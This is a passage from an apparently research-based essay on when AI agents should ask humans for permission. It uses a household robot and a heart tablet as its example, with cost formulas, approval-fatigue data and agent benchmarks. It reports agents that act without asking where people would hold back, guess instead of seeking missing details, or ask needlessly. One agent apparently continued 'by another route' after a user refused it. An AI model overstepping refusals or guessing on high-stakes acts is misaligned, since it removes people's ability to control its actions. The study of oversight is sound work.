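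| Numbers in each description | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring this share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 50 | 87% | 10¹⁰² |

At one step per second, a trillion steps take over 30,000 years. A description of the woman's evening would need to include the time, the drug, the dose, the name on the box, when she last ate and much else. Situations in a real home may cluster together, and the robot would then need fewer questions than these limits imply, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

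Computation is another obstacle. For a policy class with a VC dimension of 10, approximating every policy closely enough for the million-step example could take a list of about 10⁵⁶ policies. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

They suggest that the agent could start with a collection of data, so that it wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation as it goes. Some of this data could be answers to hypothetical queries. In the theorems, however, the mentor responds only to the situation at hand. A proof that included hypothetical cases would have to assume that people answer them as they would act in real ones, or allow for the difference.

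### What the mentor has to be like

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor always gives the same answer in the same situation, but real people often don't, especially in difficult cases. The algorithm is vulnerable to inconsistent answers because its check for unfamiliar situations never discards an answer. If the daughter once brings a tablet by mistake, that evening will count as a precedent for bringing it on every similar evening. Hedge may learn to stop proposing the tablet, but the check will no longer catch the error if Hedge does propose it.

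The mentor also sets the standard of safety. A mentor who is 99.99% safe at each step has a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps, and an agent with zero regret may do no better. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better not to use an AI system for a high-stakes job if no mentor is almost always safe at it.

Finally, the mentor only demonstrates actions and doesn't judge the alternatives, so the robot can copy the daughter safely without ever learning which actions are prohibited.

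### Noticing when to ask

The theorems also assume that the agent can measure unfamiliarity perfectly. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test of how well existing methods do this. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and succeeded about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall.

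The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert and compared several ways of deciding when it should do so. The more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step. This helped because an agent that has played for a long time has probably missed the coin, and because running to the wall does no harm in this game. Asking at random would be far less useful if pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous.

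Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones they usually have to find. A different name on a pill box is subtle too. If the name barely affects the robot's measure of distance, the robot will bring the visitor's tablet without asking, and the theorem won't apply because its assumption doesn't hold.

Agents based on language models often don't ask when they lack essential information. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading agents completed up to 89% of complex tasks when they had all the details, but as few as 4% when a few critical details were missing, because they filled the gaps with confident guesses. The theorems describe agents designed with a rule for asking, so they guarantee nothing about these agents.

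Close calls could also serve as warnings. A car that misses another by a few centimetres does no damage, but its driver learns that something was dangerous. Plaut notes that this is hard to represent in current theory, which assumes that similar situations carry similar risks, because a near miss and a crash are very similar situations with very different outcomes.

### When nobody can answer

Liaw and Plaut studied an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain safely. They showed that caution is necessary but not always enough, and also proved a positive result for an algorithm that divides situations into small regions. Within a certain distance of what the agent knows well, it acts unless it has enough evidence that acting in that region is harmful. Beyond that distance, it always abstains. This distance is larger for longer runs, so the agent explores more widely when it has more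 time to benefit from what it learns.

Average regret approaches zero if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. As with asking, the guarantee weakens exponentially as descriptions become more detailed. The agent can still cause harm, because it learns by acting in regions that may turn out to be bad. The guarantee only keeps that harm small enough for average regret to still approach zero.

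A simpler form of abstaining has had some success in tests. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 language models each attempted 144 simulated tasks using tools such as web browsers. Telling the models to stop whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores, and the researchers hadn't yet tested whether a general reminder to be careful would work as well.

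## When does asking cost less than the risk of trying?

A question takes up someone's time, and the answer may be wrong. So the household robot should sometimes skip the question and either act or leave the tablet alone. The best choice depends on how likely the act is to be forbidden, how much is at stake, and how often people answer correctly.

### Acting, asking and refraining

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to bring the woman her tablet, and could ask her daughter first. Let

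- *p* be the chance that bringing it is forbidden,
- *L* the loss if the robot brings it and it is forbidden,
- *B* the benefit if the robot brings it and it is acceptable,
- *c* the cost of asking,
- *m* the chance that the daughter approves a forbidden act, and
- *f* the chance that she refuses an acceptable one.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* |
| Ask, and obey the answer | (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *pmL* − *c* |
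| Refrain | 0 |

A robot that asks loses *c* whatever the daughter answers. It also gains *B* from an acceptable act unless she refuses by mistake, and loses *L* from a forbidden act only if she approves by mistake.

Now suppose *p* is 1%, *L* is 100,000 points, *B* is 50, *c* is 5 and *f* is 10%. Acting is worth 49.5 − 1,000, or about −950. If the daughter approves 20% of forbidden acts, asking is worth 44.55 − 200 − 5, or about −160, which is far better than acting but worse than doing nothing. If she approves only 2%, asking is worth about +20 and is the best choice. Asking is better than doing nothing only if she approves less than about 4% of forbidden acts, so catching 95% of them isn't quite enough.

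With the other numbers fixed, the best choice depends on *p* as follows.

| Chance that she approves a forbidden act | Act if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Refrain if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 9,800 and 1 in 51 | 1 in 51 |
| 20% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| 60% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 80% or more | 1 in 2,000 | Never | 1 in 2,000 |

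The range in which asking is best shrinks as her answers get worse, and disappears at 80%. In general, asking can be the best choice only if *m* + *f* + *c*/*B* is less than about 1. This condition doesn't include *L*, so if a person answers carelessly enough, asking her isn't the best choice however high the stakes are.

The table scores refraining as 0, but leaving a heart drug on the bedside table could do harm. With *m* at 20% and *p* at 1%, asking becomes the best choice again once the harm from refraining exceeds about 180 points.

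Under the formula, a large enough benefit can also outweigh a harm. A family that doesn't accept this can instead limit the chance of a forbidden act. That chance is 1% if the robot acts without asking, and 0.2% or 0.02% if it asks, depending on the daughter.

### One answer for many evenings

A hypothetical query can cover many later cases. Suppose the robot asks whether it may bring tablets from the kitchen box, and the answer will apply to 100 evenings. Suppose also that the act is acceptable on all of them or on none. The robot needs to ask only once instead of 100 times, but this saving matters little if the answer is unreliable. With *m* at 20%, relying on one quick answer is worth about −15,500 points over the 100 evenings.

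The saving matters more if the family uses it to get a better answer. With the effort of 100 quick questions, or 500 points, the daughter could read the leaflet and phone the pharmacist. If this lowers *m* from 20% to 2%, the single answer is worth 100 × (44.55 − 20) − 500, or about +1,950. Asking in advance makes that effort worthwhile, and the daughter has time for it because no one is waiting at the bedside.

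If the robot asks only once, it also repeats any mistake in her answer. There is a 0.02% chance that the act is forbidden and she approves it, and the robot would then do it 100 times. If the robot asked every evening and her mistakes were independent, the average number of forbidden acts would be the same, but the chance of at least one would be about 0.9%. Asking once is therefore safer when a single double dose could kill. When damage builds up unnoticed, asking again gives her a chance to catch the mistake.

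*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people may be reluctant to settle such questions in advance. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participants. A third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

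The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed those decisions. When the assistant then asked about actions beyond the request, this group approved 67% of them, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything and 46% in the group with the model. Of the 46 such actions that "allow" and "never" rules had settled in advance, 15 (33%) went ahead. This is some evidence for giving firm answers in advance, although the people who chose "never" may have been stricter anyway.

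These figures also give rough values for the formula. People who judged every action refused about 6% of the actions their task required and took about eight seconds per decision. Their 40% approval rate probably overstates *m*, because some people may not have minded the extra actions. For example, most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the rate is 32%, still far above the 4% needed for the tablet.

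### The labour of watching and asking

Permission isn't the only kind of human judgement with a measurable cost. Saunders and colleagues, who had a person block an agent's dangerous moves in Atari games, estimated the labour this takes as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

Here *t* is the person's time per observation, *N* is the number of dangerous examples needed by the program imitating the person, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch to see one dangerous example. In the game Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which comes to a little over four hours of the person's time.

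Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 was dangerous. If the agent had been that careful from the start, a person would have had to watch continuously for 110 days, or about 330 eight-hour working days, to collect 120 examples of danger. The safer an agent is, the longer a person has to watch it to teach a program what danger looks like. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the danger is walking off a ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimated that the watching would take at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges.

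Hypothetical queries can reduce ρ, because a search such as ReQueST's can generate dangerous cases instead of waiting for the agent to encounter them. If half of the generated clips showed the danger, ρ would be 2, and 120 dangerous examples would require 240 clips. At a minute per clip, roughly the pace of the contractor who sketched rewards in the 3D study, this would take four hours, however careful the agent was. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes.

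The simulator also requires human labour. In the 3D study, Rahtz and colleagues used 160 hours of labour to record exploration and 10 hours to judge clips. If ReQueST's 3- to 20-fold reduction in unsafe events is applied to the standard agent's 900 falls, it avoided 600 to 855 falls, using 12 to 17 minutes of labour per fall avoided. Judging clips took about one minute of that.

At a wage of $20 an hour, each avoided fall cost about $4 to $6, so the method would pay for itself even if the accidents were quite minor. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of computing, any falls during tuning, and the smaller number of apples the ReQueST agent collected. A real home might also require much more labour.

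### How often people say yes

Coding agents provide the most evidence about the burden of asking in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 cases in which Claude Code stopped working on its own. About 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval for an action. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

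Users approved nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93%, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, users who read every prompt should still approve about 99%.

The controlled comparison with 1,053 testers is more worrying, because every tester saw a dangerous command. They approved it 86% of the time, which is above the 80% at which asking stops being worthwhile in the tablet example. If people never refused acceptable acts, that threshold would rise to 90%, so asking these testers would have been useful only in a narrow range of cases.

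According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A plan describes a whole course of action before any of it has happened, so reviewing one is more like answering a hypothetical question than approving the next command is. Users may reject plans for being poor rather than for crossing a boundary, but the difference suggests that they are at least reading the plans.

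A request can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, means approving whatever code that file contains. The household robot would make the same mistake if it asked, "May I complete the evening routine?"

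### When more questions mean less safety

People who answer many similar questions tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. In Anthropic's comparison, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share they missed, *m* in the formula, was therefore already about 83% early on and rose to about 95% with fatigue.

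Each question takes time and also tires the person answering, which can make mistakes more likely. In the tablet example, every percentage point added to *m* lowers the value of asking by 10 points, twice the deduction for the question itself. Suppose the daughter would approve a forbidden tablet 2% of the time if the robot asked her about nothing else, but 20% of the time if it also asked about glasses of water, curtains and the radio. Those extra questions would lower the value of the tablet question by 180 points, changing it from the best choice to one worse than refraining.

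Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model scored the risk of each action, and a simulated reviewer judged those above a threshold. The reviewer caught every dangerous action for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews, depending on the run. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each review, until it reached 20%.

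| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at the best share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The best share to send also depends on how well the program identifies dangerous actions, because an action it doesn't send gets no review.

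In Yan's study, the people who judged all 18 actions approved the smallest share of those that went beyond the request. The other two groups answered only 10 or 11 questions on average and approved a larger share, which suggests that the number of questions isn't the only reason people approve such actions. Eighteen questions may be too few to tire anyone, or people may pay less attention when they believe a model or a rule has already dealt with the dangers.

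### Spending attention where it matters

To interrupt the daughter less often, the robot can ask only about acts that people couldn't undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify about a million actions by agents, and Claude labeled only 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would ask once in 125 actions. But Claude may have mislabeled some actions, and the share could be different outside software engineering, which accounted for half of them. People can also forbid reversible acts, and the agent wouldn't ask about those.

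*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action, so that hard-to-reverse actions can carry a stronger warning or need a second confirmation. It also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, rather than growing trust. A robot that took 50 hurried approvals as proof that the daughter no longer minds would be mistaking her tiredness for acceptance. One participant refused several requests, then saw the agent continue by another route.

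Other remedies change the reviewer's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, adding deliberate friction to keep them engaged, and flagging approvals that look careless. It also recommends that people not approve actions they benefit from. In a family, this might mean that the brother who wants a quiet evening doesn't decide about a sedative.

An agent can also look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Once an agent has finished the work it can do without the missing information, it should search again or ask depending on how its number of failed searches compares with two thresholds. It can keep searching while it waits for a reply and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. For example, the robot could check today's compartment in the pill box while the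 daughter is busy. But Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* points out that some questions are about preferences that only the user can settle. The robot couldn't learn whether the daughter minds it waking her mother by searching the house.

Predicted answers and agents that ask less as they learn can further reduce the number of questions people have to answer. But according to the review *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial systems still often give users a poor choice between answering a great many prompts and handing the decision to an automated reviewer they may have little control over.

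Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. As users gain experience with Claude Code, the share of sessions in which they approve everything automatically rises from about 20% to over 40%, but they also interrupt the agent more often, from 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving actions to monitoring them. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the evidence on fatigue supports it for routine actions. Monitoring is a weak substitute for approval when an action is irreversible, because an interruption can come too late.

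### Agents that ask too little or too much

All of this assumes the agent can tell which cases deserve a question. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The models could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three computer science students judged the same scenarios. The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where most of the students would have acted.

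Every model also asked less often when it had to do the task itself. Pochampally tested this on 48 of the scenarios by giving the models simulated tools instead of a proposed action to judge. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, so a designer who had tested only its judgement would have expected it to ask about ten times as often as it did.

Telling an agent to ask more or less often doesn't reliably help. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave agents data-science tasks, some of which lacked essential information. When the instructions encouraged questions, the agents asked many needless questions about complete tasks. When the instructions discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked questions on 94% of the tasks with an unclear target and on none of the complete ones. But on tasks that left out how to measure success, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked only 5% of the time and GPT-5.4 never did.

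*HiL-Bench* penalizes an agent both for asking irrelevant questions and for failing to obtain missing details. Precision is the share of its questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of the missing details that it obtains. The score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a task lacks four details. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of which obtain all the details, has a precision of 8% and scores 15%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest has a recall of 25% and scores 40%. No model tested scored consistently high on both measures.

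This score is less suitable for prohibitions because it ignores what each question is about. If one of the four missing details is whether the woman has already taken her tablet, the agent that guessed may kill her, which is far worse than the annoyance of the other agent's 50 questions.

Explicit rules seem to work better than a general instruction. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, they were at least 97% accurate. Designers could therefore work out in advance which acts justify asking first and write rules for them, such as "always ask before handling a medicine that isn't in today's compartment". They would still need to check that the agent follows the rules when it acts.

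### When trying is defensible

Acting without asking is easiest to defend when a mistake would do little harm. In the tablet example with *m* at 2%, acting is best when *L* is below about 1,000 points, asking is best from there up to about 200,000, and refraining is best above that.

A mistake often does less harm if someone can undo it. If a user tells an agent to clean up generated files, the agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. Pochampally points out that deleting the thumbnail permanently is different, even though the instruction is the same. Anthropic similarly lets Claude Code edit files within a project without approval, because users can review the changes later through version control.

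Even so, people may forbid an act that the robot could undo.

An agent may also forget what it learned from a single trial. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, an agent that had mastered Pong still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in every 100 episodes. It kept forgetting the penalty as it learned, and its attempts became rarer only when the researchers stopped it from learning. If nothing else blocks the act, learning by trial may therefore lead to repeated accidents.

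A contained test can keep even serious mistakes from doing harm. For example, the robot's makers could let it hand peppermints to a mannequin. For software, Anthropic describes a sandbox, an isolated area where an agent can't damage anything outside. A sandbox takes work to maintain, though, and giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. AISI's hacking test reached real people and organisations because the testers had left internet access on. Designers need to check the test environment as carefully as the agent before they let the agent try dangerous acts.

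Trying may also be the only way to learn about consequences that nobody can foresee. If the daughter has no idea whether two drugs are dangerous together, she is as likely to approve a harmful combination as a harmless one. This makes *m* equal to 1 − *f* in the formula, so asking her is never the best choice, even if it costs nothing. Someone who knows more might help, but for a new drug there may be no such person.

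Suppose there is a 1% chance that the combination is harmful, one trial would show whether it is, and the other numbers are as before. If the drugs are safe together, the robot gains 50 points every evening from then on. Over *n* evenings, trying is worth 49.5*n* − 1,000 points on average, which is positive from the 21st evening. That calculation is sensible if the loss is a broken appliance, but if the loss is the woman's life, the robot accepts a 1% chance of killing her in exchange for three weeks of convenience, because someone set the loss from her death at 100,000 points.

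The robot can therefore still ask the woman about the risk, even though she can't predict the outcome. It could say, "Nobody knows how these two drugs combine. Would you be willing to try a small dose while the nurse is here?" She is the one who would bear the risk, and she can decide whether to accept it.
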